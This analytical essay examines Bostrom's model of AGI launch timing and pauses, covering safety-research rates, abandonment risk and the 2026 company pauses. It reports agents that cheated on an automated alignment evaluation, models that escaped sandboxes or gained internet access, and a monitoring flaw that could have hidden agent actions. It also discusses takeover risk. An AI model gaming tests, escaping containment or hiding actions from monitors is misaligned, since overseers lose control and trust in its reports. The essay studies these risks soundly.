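In the model, the only harm from bringing AGI forward is the loss of some years of Phase 1 research. A real race might also make developers less careful or less willing to pause at the end. Bostrom doubts that anyone can change AGI's arrival date very much, since technical difficulty and competitive investment largely determine it. He thinks company leaders and governments may have more control over the pause, and that small changes to its length probably matter more.

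Even that control may be limited, because Bostrom says the leading company is only a few months ahead. A lead of 3.6 months would cover Phase 2a, which cuts the risk from 30% to 20.9%. To get the rest of the windfall, the leader would need its rivals to wait too.

### Danger before the pause, and missing theory

The case for a late pause depends on humanity reaching that point safely and on researchers being able to study the system without losing control of it. A system capable enough to be worth studying might escape during testing, or a somewhat weaker one might cause a catastrophe before the pause begins.

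To compare that danger with the windfall, suppose the choice is between a 1.3-year pause with the finished system and 1.3 extra years of ordinary research before anyone builds it. If q starts at 30%, the late pause lowers it to 15.7%, while the extra research lowers it only to 28.1%. The late pause is still better unless the system has more than about a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe while researchers are studying it. Someone who trusts the containment would put that chance far below 15%, but someone who thinks a superintelligent system could defeat any containment people can build might put it higher.

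*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* says that if methods for controlling AI stop working before the planned stopping point, continuing to that point before pausing would probably carry a substantial risk of AI takeover. Developers could instead pause at the last stage where people can still control the systems they have. In at least one scenario, though, the roadmap says total risk is probably lowest if developers accept some danger of losing control earlier on, because this would leave more time to make it safe to hand work over to AI. This judgement about relative risks is close to Bostrom's preference for saving time until late.

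Bostrom accepts that near-AGI systems could make the world more dangerous by spreading the means to build biological weapons or by raising tensions to the point of war. If AGI is already available and the starting risk is 20%, doubling the death rate after AGI becomes possible shortens the best pause in his model from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. The model therefore treats the new danger as a reason to launch sooner. The danger could equally be a reason to stop before building near-AGI systems, but the model includes only pauses that begin after AGI exists.

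Another objection is that the windfall may depend on theory that nobody has yet developed. Researchers gain little from access to a system if they do not know which measurements would show that it is safe. If they need several years to develop that theory first, getting the system early would waste much of the opportunity.

In the five-year example, suppose the burst of progress happens only if theorists have had 3.7 years to prepare. A developer who takes that time and then pauses for 1.3 years still launches with a 13.0% risk. A developer who reaches AGI immediately lacks the theory, and might make progress at 10% a year during the first 1.3 years of study instead of at 70% and then 25%. The risk after five years would then be 21.6%, whereas the two plans were equally safe in the original calculation. The advice to hurry therefore depends on whether progress is limited mainly by access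 to advanced systems or by understanding of what to do with them, and no experiment has settled that.

### Expert estimates of risk against lead time

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimates how the risk of AI takeover varies with the time and effort available for safety work. He estimates a 7% risk if strong international cooperation provides ten years for this work, and 75% if there is almost no dedicated safety effort. His estimates fall between these if the US government secures one to three years of lead time, or if a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months.

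The extra time is presumably not the only reason the risk is 68 points lower in the world with ten years. That world also has far more political will, international cooperation and investment in safety, and its AI capabilities grow more slowly, all of which would presumably lower the risk even without the extra time. If time accounted for the whole difference, the risk would fall by an average of 6.8 points a year, or about 21% of the remaining risk each year. The 21% is best read as an upper limit on what his numbers imply for time alone. His estimates are also for AI takeover, which is close to q on the impersonal view but would not necessarily kill anyone.

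The comparison does support the weaker conclusion that safety work can reduce the risk by more than a trivial amount. An informed researcher who takes the danger seriously thinks preparation could remove about nine-tenths of it. However, this is one person's judgement, and no outcome has tested it.

The next table converts the available figures into the same unit, the fall over one year from a starting risk of 30%.

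| Source of the figure | Status | Fall in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, long after AGI arrives | Modelling assumption | 0.6 points |
| McAleese | Judgement | 1 point |
| Bostrom, before AGI | Modelling assumption | 1.5 to 3 points |
| Binder | Illustrative assumption | 3 points |
| Greenblatt, crediting time with the whole difference | Upper limit from a judgement | 6.3 points |
| Bostrom, first year with the real system | Modelling assumption | 12.9 points |

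The figures differ by a factor of about 20, but even the smallest is more than eight times the 0.07 points that stagnation would add at a hazard of 0.1% a year. Someone who starts from a risk of 30% and rejects delay because of stagnation therefore has to believe that safety progress is slower than anyone making these guesses assumed. Their agreement is only weak evidence that delay is worthwhile, because they are guessing and have read one another's work.

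### What automated safety research has achieved

People who hope for faster progress than in the past would probably point first to AI itself. If AI systems can do safety research, a year of delay might allow much more of it than it used to. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some of the best measurements so far. Two of its three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, which also makes the model that carried out the research.

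They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing tests can measure, including deception, flattery of users' mistaken beliefs and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read the literature, propose a training method, write a short paper explaining it and then train a small language model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests of the behaviour. The agents could see the scores but not the test questions before trying again.

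To guard against false improvement, the researchers rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept one further test for each behaviour hidden from the agents. On all ten behaviours, the highest-scoring method also improved results on the hidden test. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost all cases they reduced the bad behaviour in longer simulated conversations.

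For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviours. The best automated method beat the best human proposal on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people had to submit an idea without seeing any results, whereas the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The automated score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts on a noisy measure, which biases it upwards. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for dividing the work so that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

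In an early trial on a larger model, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, bringing its scores on the ten behaviours close to those of the released model. They used about 2,400 training examples, a hundredth to a thousandth of what developers of published open models have used for this stage. Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only the ten behaviours and does not show that overall alignment improved as much.

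### Why fixing measured failures does not give k

These experiments show that one part of safety research can now be done much faster and at much lower cost. To estimate k, the proportional yearly fall in AI failure risk, from these results, one would need to know how much of q comes from the kind of failure this research addresses. A method that closes half the gap to a perfect score on a deception test may not halve the chance that a superintelligent system deceives its operators, and is even less likely to halve the chance of catastrophe.

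Suppose that, of a 30% risk, 10 points come from failures that researchers can already measure and 20 points come from problems that nobody knows how to test for. Automated research halves the first part every year but reduces the second by only 2% a year. In the first year, q falls from 30% to 24.6%, a proportional fall of 18%. After ten years the measurable part is almost gone, but q is still 16.3% and falling by only 2% a year. The risk falls quickly and then slowly, as in Bostrom's schedule, but for a different reason. Making the research agents ten times faster would hardly change the risk after ten years.

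*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why much of the problem may belong to the slow part. It distinguishes tasks with clear standards of success from tasks on which human judgement is systematically unreliable. Developers cannot test a powerful system by giving it the chance to cause a catastrophe, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. Chen and colleagues accept this distinction, and chose measurable failures partly because mistakes there are less likely to go unnoticed.

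Their own results illustrate the difficulty. When the agents trained against only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. A general improvement required several different tests of the same behaviour. The researchers could use a hidden test to check that they had succeeded, but nobody can run such a test of whether a superintelligent system will take over the world.

Combining evidence is also difficult, even when each study is sound. Suppose five studies all suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five mislead is 1 in 100,000. If they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all five would mislead if it were, the chance is at least 1 in 20. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse for automated research, because agents built from the same model share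 training data and weaknesses. More studies from the same agents may then add much less assurance than the same number of independent studies would.

The agents can also mislead on purpose. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating, a figure that leaves out any cheating the monitors missed. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and others built training data to imitate the tests or hid a step that broke the rules. Ord raises a more serious worry, that a single misaligned model that designs its successors could pass on its goals to a line of more capable models. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that even without deliberate sabotage, automated research could lead developers to believe a dangerous system is safe.

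Such a mistake could greatly reduce humanity's chance of a good outcome. For example, automated research might seem to halve AI risk every year when the risk actually falls by 5% a year. If the risk started at 30% and the stagnation hazard were 0.1% a year, the developers would launch after less than eight years, believing the risk was about 0.14% when it was really about 20%. Had they known the real rate, they would have waited about 54 years, and humanity's chance of a good outcome would have been 93% instead of 79%.

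Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways to make automated research trustworthy on the harder tasks. Developers could train agents on work that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over. They could also use scalable oversight, which improves people's ability to supervise the work, for instance by breaking a hard question into easier ones. The authors report minimal progress so far in training agents to do these harder tasks reliably, despite considerable effort. A breakthrough would raise k for the part of the risk that now falls slowly, but a year of work towards one might not improve results on any existing safety test.

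## How a delay can backfire or become permanent

The break-even rule assumes that a year of delay provides a year of safety work and then ends. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause on AI, or even a campaign for one, could turn out worse than that. Most would make AI more dangerous when it arrived, which shrinks the yearly fall in AI failure risk, q. A pause might also never end. Humanity would then lose the benefits of successful AI, much as it would if a catastrophe struck during the wait, so the yearly chance of permanently abandoning AI belongs on the same side of the rule as the stagnation hazard, λ.

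### Delays that make AI more dangerous

A pause by careful developers can let careless ones catch up. Suppose a leading company could launch AI today with a 30% risk of failure, or wait a year and launch with a 27% risk. If there is a 5% chance that a rival launches first during that year, with a 60% risk, the expected risk after waiting is 28.65%. Waiting then reduces the risk by 1.35 percentage points instead of 3. If the rival's chance of launching first were above about 9%, waiting would increase the risk, even if stagnation carried no danger. If the rival's system had a 40% risk, the threshold would be 23%. A company that overestimates the risk of its competitors' systems will therefore launch too soon, and every company can make this mistake about the others.

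Unused computing power builds up during a pause. If a government bans large training runs while chip factories keep working and researchers keep finding better algorithms, developers can train a much stronger model when the ban ends than when it began. This gap is called an overhang. AI would then advance in a jump, skipping the weaker systems that could have revealed dangers early. In the extreme case Bostrom describes, the ban lasts until dangerous systems can run on consumer hardware, where no government could control them.

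An overhang cancels part of what safety research achieves. Five years of research that cut q by 10% a year would lower it from 30% to 17.7%. If the jump then raised the launch risk by 50%, q would be 26.6%, and the average yearly fall would be 0.7 percentage points instead of 2.5. This smaller fall is still several times the loss from stagnation at a hazard of 0.1% a year. But if the jump raised the risk by more than about 69%, the five-year pause would be worse than no pause.

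A delay may also push AI work into secret projects. A moratorium that exempted national security would shift AI work from companies to armed forces, where Bostrom expects more emphasis on destructive uses, less democratic oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. If secrecy halved the rate of safety progress, the first year of waiting would reduce the risk by 1.5 percentage points instead of 3. Secret projects also make it easier for a small group to seize power with AI, a danger that technical safety research does little to reduce.

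Finally, a pause can come too early. People may decide that it was pointless and refuse another one when it would do more good. On Bostrom's schedule of safety progress, a year's pause now would lower q from 30% to 28.5%, and a second year's pause once the system is finished would lower it to 16.2%. The later pause alone would lower it to 17.1%. The early pause therefore lowers q by less than one point if the later one still happens, but raises it by more than 11 points if it prevents the later one. On average, the early pause increases AI risk if it raises the chance of losing the later one by more than about 7 percentage points.

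### The chance that a ban never ends

People often put off something unpleasant when the moment comes. Bostrom's example is a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. A government that had agreed to launch AI in 2040 might decide in 2040 to wait a little longer, and decide the same at every later date. This could happen without anyone changing their mind, if each new group in charge is young and healthy enough to prefer waiting for decades. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases, and worries mainly about a single dominant actor or an international body with wide discretion.

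Suppose each year of delay carries a 1% chance that the world gives up on advanced AI for good, and that this counts as a total loss. That raises the effective hazard from λ = 0.1% a year to 1.1%. In the worked example, where q starts at 30% and falls by 10% a year, the first year of waiting now lowers the chance of a good outcome by 0.77 points instead of 0.07. The fall in q still adds 3 points, so waiting is right at first. But the optimal delay drops from 33 years to 11, and the best achievable chance of a good outcome drops from 95.9% to about 80%. A planner who overlooked abandonment and aimed for 33 years would have a 69% chance, slightly worse than building AI today.

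Whether abandonment is a total loss depends on what happens afterwards. Let a be the yearly chance of abandonment, and let u be the value of a future without advanced AI, as a share of the value of a successful transition. Abandonment replaces a 1 − q chance of success with a future worth u, so waiting pays as long as

−q′(t) > λ(1 − q(t)) + a(1 − q(t) − u)

The last term can be negative. If q is 30% and u is 80%, abandoning AI is better than launching it today, so the chance of abandonment becomes a reason to wait. The table uses a = 1% and λ = 0.1%.

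| Value of a future without AI (u) | Points lost in the first year of waiting | Optimal delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.77 | 11 years |
| 50% | 0.27 | 17 years |
| 70% | 0.07 | 21 years |
| 90% | −0.13 (a gain) | 27 years |

If the hazard never fell and nothing else ended stagnation, a world without AI would last 1,000 years on average. On the impersonal view, that is a tiny part of what humanity could have, so u would be close to zero and the elevenfold increase would still hold. But future generations might lift the ban. Humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving a century-long ban. If research had continued during the ban, people could then build a much safer system, so u would be near 90%. Growth might also return without AI. If stagnation has a 2% chance of ending each year, as in an earlier example, the chance that it ends before a catastrophe is about 95%.

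Counting abandonment as a total loss assumes that nobody ever lifts the ban and that nothing else makes the world safe. Few people can predict politics centuries ahead well enough to know that. The elevenfold figure for a 1% yearly chance of abandonment is therefore an upper limit, and the 1% is only an illustration.

### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom compares three kinds of pause and finds the most attractive to be one that a leading developer takes alone, in which it uses some or all of its lead for extra precautions. This pause needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, so *a* is close to zero. However, leads are short, and Bostrom finds it unclear who is ahead. If the case for caution were very strong, the competitor might agree to stop as well, perhaps with some encouragement from the government.

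A government moratorium can last longer, but it adds the dangers of pointless bureaucracy, military exemptions and leaders who use AI to entrench themselves. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to outlast its purpose if it comes from a mass movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it on technical grounds. A government could instead permit AGI once developers had met certain safety standards. That would tie the length of the delay to the fall in q, as the break-even rule requires, but it could be difficult to write precise enough standards.

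An international prohibition with no exemptions would close the military loophole if inspectors could verify it. It would also be the hardest to reverse. Progress abroad pushes a government to lift a national moratorium, but under a tightly enforced global ban there would be no such progress. Bostrom also fears that the enforcement system could grow into a global totalitarian one. If enforcement were loose, development would continue in the least cooperative states and in secret programmes. Stricter enforcement therefore reduces the danger from careless rivals but makes permanent abandonment more likely.

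A more limited agreement might avoid some of these problems. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that the biggest data centres were idle.

### How supporters of a pause reply

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. A ban this broad would leave little overhang. According to Bostrom, their proposed treaty has no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. They suggest a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help humanity through the transition.

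Yudkowsky and Soares regard disaster as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence, and on that view abandoning AI permanently would sacrifice very little. If q is 95%, AI has only a 5% chance of going well, so a 1% yearly chance of abandonment reduces the chance of a good outcome by only 0.05 percentage points a year. Safety research would then justify waiting if it lowered q by as little as 0.06% a year, even with abandonment counted as a total loss. This follows for anyone who accepts the 95%, but at a q of 30%, research has to lower q by about 2.6% a year to justify the same risk of abandonment.

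Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. He would end the pause if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and the United States would then resume as slowly as it could without losing.

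The option to resume keeps the chance of abandonment low while negotiations last, and limits the ground lost to rivals. If the talks succeeded, enforcing the agreement could still make the delay permanent. Governments also might not negotiate seriously. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers international restraint one of the hardest parts of the problem, but warns against dismissing it, because political will might change dramatically once AI begins to transform the world, and governments have made efforts on that scale before.

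### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, also described slower releases of new models. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said the pause lasted two weeks for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) aimed at deployment. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

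In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's services, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring, then resumed on 1 October.

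OpenAI's repairs did address containment, but outsiders have not confirmed all of its claims about its defences. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One of these weaknesses could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

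Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Later in the year, Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no incident prompted the postponement. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

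techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Its author still believes that something was delayed, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. He also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime. Postponing a training run at one company does not necessarily delay advanced AI by the same amount.

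These pauses are close to the first of Bostrom's three kinds, since each company stopped on its own and accepted the competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the company's September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it paused without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. According to techtrenches.dev, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

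OpenAI's quick return to work shows that a company can reverse a short pause. It provides almost no evidence about the 1% yearly chance of abandonment, because at that rate an 11-day pause would become permanent only about once in 3,300 cases. Competition also gave OpenAI a strong reason to resume, which a global ban would remove.

Neither company published estimates of q from before and after its pause. Counts of repaired flaws and scores on safety tests cannot replace those estimates. The expected changes are also small. The table shows how far q would fall from 30% if each delay were spent entirely on safety work, at the worked example's rate and at the 70% a year that Bostrom assumes for the first months with a finished AGI.

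| Delay | Fall in q at 10% a year | Fall in q at 70% a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September (11 days) | 0.1 points | 1.1 points |
| OpenAI, August (2 weeks) | 0.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Anthropic, pretraining (6 weeks) | 0.4 points | 3.9 points |

No existing test could detect a change of that size in the probability of a catastrophe.

### Amodei's extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked in September for a much longer delay. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. He saw little point in a pause in 2023, because studying the models of that time to understand dangerous AI was like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn much more from them. Bostrom gives a similar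 reason for pausing late, although Amodei would start before AGI exists.

He does not put a number on the reduction. If the risk fell by 10% a year, a two-year delay would lower q from 30% to 24.3%, while the loss from stagnation would be about 0.15 points. Even with a 1% yearly chance of abandonment, counted as a total loss, the chance of a good outcome would rise from 70% to 74%. On Bostrom's schedule for a finished AGI, a two-year delay would halve the risk, which better fits the word "greatly".

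Amodei calls this "pacing the frontier", a phrase he links to the letter of the same name, and says it does not mean halting training. He proposes three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check whether it was keeping its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

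Amodei also wants to stop China from overtaking the United States during the slowdown. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he supports, including restrictions on chip exports and stronger protection against model theft. These would lower the chance that a rival used the delay to get ahead, but they could make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of several rival companies backed Amodei, while President Trump rejected a slowdown. China's *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

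In November, Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed legislation that would include a 60- to 90-day waiting period before a company could use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. During that time, the new model may do safety and security research but not research on making AI more capable. This should help safety work keep up. However, techtrenches.dev objects that Anthropic itself decides which research belongs in each category.

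Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the 14-day waiting period in Anthropic's voluntary rule is hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Anthropic's models would follow once AI began to improve itself rapidly. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add at most 12 weeks in total, while the 60 to 90 days in the proposed law would add at most 12 to 18 months. Of the two, only the law could provide roughly the extra year that Amodei asked for.

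## How mortality, income and discounting change the answer

The cost of an extra year of waiting depends on what a planner counts. The calculations so far have mostly counted humanity's survival, and in the worked example this put the cost of the first year at 0.07 percentage points. Counting the roughly 62 million ordinary deaths in that year raises the cost to about 1.7 points. Counting lost income instead puts the cost anywhere from about half a point to below zero, depending on how much people gain from becoming richer.

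### When only the long-term future counts

Bostrom's earlier paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) showed that, on the impersonal view, even a very long delay to technology can be right if it makes humanity more likely to survive, because any plausible delay is tiny compared with the future. If a successful civilisation would last a billion years, all equally valuable, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of the future's value, which is about as much as we would gain by raising the probability of survival by one percentage point.

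This exchange rate assumes that waiting is safe. With a stagnation hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity would almost certainly not survive 10 million years. If AI failure risk is 30%, lowering it by one percentage point justifies only about 14 years of delay at that hazard. In the billion-year example, each year of delay loses about a million times as much expected value through the hazard as through lost time. On the impersonal view, a planner can therefore ignore lost time, and the argument for haste has to rest on the stagnation hazard, λ.

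A planner who discounts at 1% a year gives a benefit 1% less weight for each year it is postponed. If life before AI counts for little compared with life after it, this has the same effect on the break-even rule as adding one percentage point to the annual stagnation hazard. In the worked example, a 1% rate cuts the best delay from 33 years to 11, and a 3% rate cuts it to less than three.

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life lived 500 years from now counts about one three-millionth as much as a life today. Someone who wants to end stagnation for the sake of humanity's distant future therefore cannot also use this rate to make the losses from delay look large.

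### When only people now alive count

The simplest model in Bostrom's 2026 paper, called go/no-go, compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom supposes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. This implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

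If the launch kills everyone with probability q, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − q) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any q below about 97%.

The go/no-go model leaves out the option of launching later at a lower risk. To include it, let m0 be the yearly chance of death before AI, 1/40, and m1 the chance after a successful launch, 1/1400. A person's remaining life expectancy if the launch happens at time t is

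L(t) = (1 − e^(−m0t))/m0 + e^(−m0t) × (1 − q(t))/m1

The first term is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Differentiating shows that waiting adds to life expectancy as long as

−q′(t) > m0(1 − q(t)) − m1

This is the break-even rule with ordinary mortality in place of the stagnation hazard, apart from the small correction m1. At an AI risk of 30%, the right side is about 1.7 percentage points a year, roughly 24 times the 0.07 points in the impersonal example. If q falls from q0 at the rate k, the best delay is

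t* = (1/k) × ln(q0(m0 + k)/(m0 − m1))

With a starting risk of 30% and safety progress of 10% a year, the formula gives a delay of about 4.5 years, compared with 33 years on the impersonal view. The table shows what each group would lose under the other's plan.

| Launch date | AI failure risk | Humanity's chance of a good outcome | Remaining life expectancy of people now alive |
|---|---|---|---|
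| Now | 30% | 70% | 980 years |
| After 4.5 years | 18.6% | 81% | 1,022 years |
| After 33 years | 0.9% | 95.9% | 630 years |

Moving from the long delay to the short one adds almost 400 years to the life expectancy of people now alive, because 56% of them would otherwise die before the launch. It also lowers humanity's chance of a good outcome by 15 percentage points. Both plans use the same forecasts, so better evidence about AI risk would not settle the choice between them.

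Stagnation has very little to do with the shorter delay. Adding a stagnation hazard of 0.1% a year to everyone's risk of death shortens the delay only from 4.5 years to 4.2. The result would be almost the same in a booming economy with no risk of nuclear war, as long as people continued to age and die. Bostrom's short delays therefore mainly reflect the death rate and are not evidence that stagnation is dangerous.

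### How much depends on curing old age

Most of the benefit in this model comes from the jump in life expectancy to 1,400 years. Bostrom also considers a case in which AI adds only 20 years to people's remaining lives. If the alternative is never launching, the highest risk worth accepting for an immediate launch then falls from 97% to 33%. In the worked example of the timing formula, the same change lengthens the best delay from 4.5 years to nearly 15.

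Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence. If ordinary research doubled people's remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the best delay would be about ten years. Bostrom agrees that the prospect of an effective anti-ageing treatment could justify a much longer wait. In his example, if people became confident that a treatment to slow age-related decline by 90% was five years away, they might prefer to launch AI in 50 years, because most of them would expect to be alive to benefit and the wait would carry no more risk of death than about ten years does now.

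He doesn't estimate the probability of such a breakthrough, although few other inputs could change his answer so much. He does argue that even AI systems close to AGI probably wouldn't lower the world's death rate quickly, because new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. That argument is strongest for delays of a few years, because ordinary medicine would have much more time to lower the death rate over several decades.

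### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom next supposes that people care less about years of life that come later. In the go/no-go model, a discount rate of 3% a year lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 44%. At that rate, a life of 1,400 years counts as less than twice as good as a life of 40, since most of the extra years are far away. Discounting has less effect on the choice of launch date, raising the best delay from 4.5 years to 6.5.

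He then allows for life after AI being better as well as longer. Without discounting, making each year twice as good hardly changes the best delay, because 1,400 years of life is already such a large gain. With a 3% discount rate, it cuts the best delay from 6.5 years to 1.8.

Discounting can push the launch date in either direction. An impatient person dislikes risking the next few decades of life, which is a reason to wait, but also dislikes waiting for a better life, which is a reason to launch sooner. The first effect is stronger if AI would only lengthen life, but the second can be stronger if AI would also make life much better. Bostrom points out that the effect of quality of life is limited, because even an infinitely good future is worth nothing to people who die in a failed launch. With a 3% discount rate and safety progress of 10% a year, waiting is right at any AI risk above about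 34%, however good life afterwards would be.

Finally, people may not value their thousandth year as much as their fiftieth. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom represents this aversion to risk with a formula from health economics, in which doubling a lifespan makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable. Under that formula, the coin toss is a bad bet, but the gamble on 1,400 years still looks good because the possible gain is so large. If both lifespans were fixed and future years were not discounted, the highest acceptable risk in the go/no-go model would fall only from 97% to 93%.

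The next table applies these adjustments to the worked example, each added to the ones above it from the second row onwards.

| What the planner counts | Best delay | AI failure risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's survival only, with a 0.1% stagnation hazard | 33 years | 0.9% |
| Years of life for people now alive | 4.5 years | 18.6% |
| The same, discounted at 3% a year | 6.5 years | 15.1% |
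| Life after AI also twice as good | 1.8 years | 24.7% |
| Moderate risk aversion as well | 4.1 years | 19.5% |

The four person-affecting rows differ from one another by less than five years, but each differs from the impersonal row by at least 26 years. Discount rates and attitudes to risk matter less here than whether future generations count.

### Differences between the old and the young

People now alive would disagree widely about when to launch AI, because their remaining life expectancies vary around the average of 40 years. Under the undiscounted formula, a person with 60 years left would want to wait about eight years in the worked example, while a person with less than about 22 years left would want an immediate launch, despite the 30% risk. Bostrom adds that the poor and the ill should also prefer an earlier date on a narrow view of self-interest, because they have less to lose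 and more to gain.

Bostrom thinks a government that gives extra weight to the worst off, an approach philosophers call prioritarianism, would generally choose an earlier launch date. On average, people in poorer countries are younger than people in rich countries but still have fewer years left to live.

Bostrom discusses what he calls the "full cup" view, which would favour a later launch date. It holds that a person who has reached about 70 has had a full life and loses little by dying. The interests of the young would then matter most, and an early launch would threaten the decades they could otherwise expect. Bostrom rejects this view and suggests that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because illness and loneliness so often come with them. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining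 year for excellent health.

In the online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the calculation leaves out ordinary wishes people have beyond their own lifespan, such as wanting their children to be happy or the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He thinks concern for children favours a later launch and concern for parents an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out.

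No such consideration offsets the wish for the world to continue. He would leave that wish to an impersonal analysis, but people alive now hold it. A parent who would accept a 19% chance of dying in an operation might well refuse the same risk if their children would die with them.

### The objection that the bargain kills almost everyone

Another objection starts from a footnote in Bostrom's paper, where he writes that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies at launch. On that reading, the go/no-go model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with the remaining 3% living for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second bargain monstrous. Yet it is better than the first for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the survivors could have children and rebuild. The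 first should therefore seem at least as bad.

Bostrom replied that the go/no-go model shows only that, on its assumptions, launching raises average life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. The model leaves out how the gains are distributed and the possibility that extra years become less valuable, which is why he goes on to more complicated models. He also argued that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected numbers were the same. A lottery that killed most people and gave the rest very long lives would also produce extreme inequality, which some people object to in itself.

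The reply addresses the 97% figure, but the same comparison applies to the later models at lower levels of risk. In the worked example, the best launch date for people now alive carries an 18.6% chance of killing them all, or about 1.5 billion expected deaths in a population of eight billion. Few people would defend a policy that was certain to kill 1.5 billion people to give the rest very long lives. Those who accept the gamble but reject the policy need to explain the difference. Bostrom's distinction between killing people and letting technology advance is weaker when a government or company deliberately launches a system that it believes has an 18.6% chance of killing everyone.

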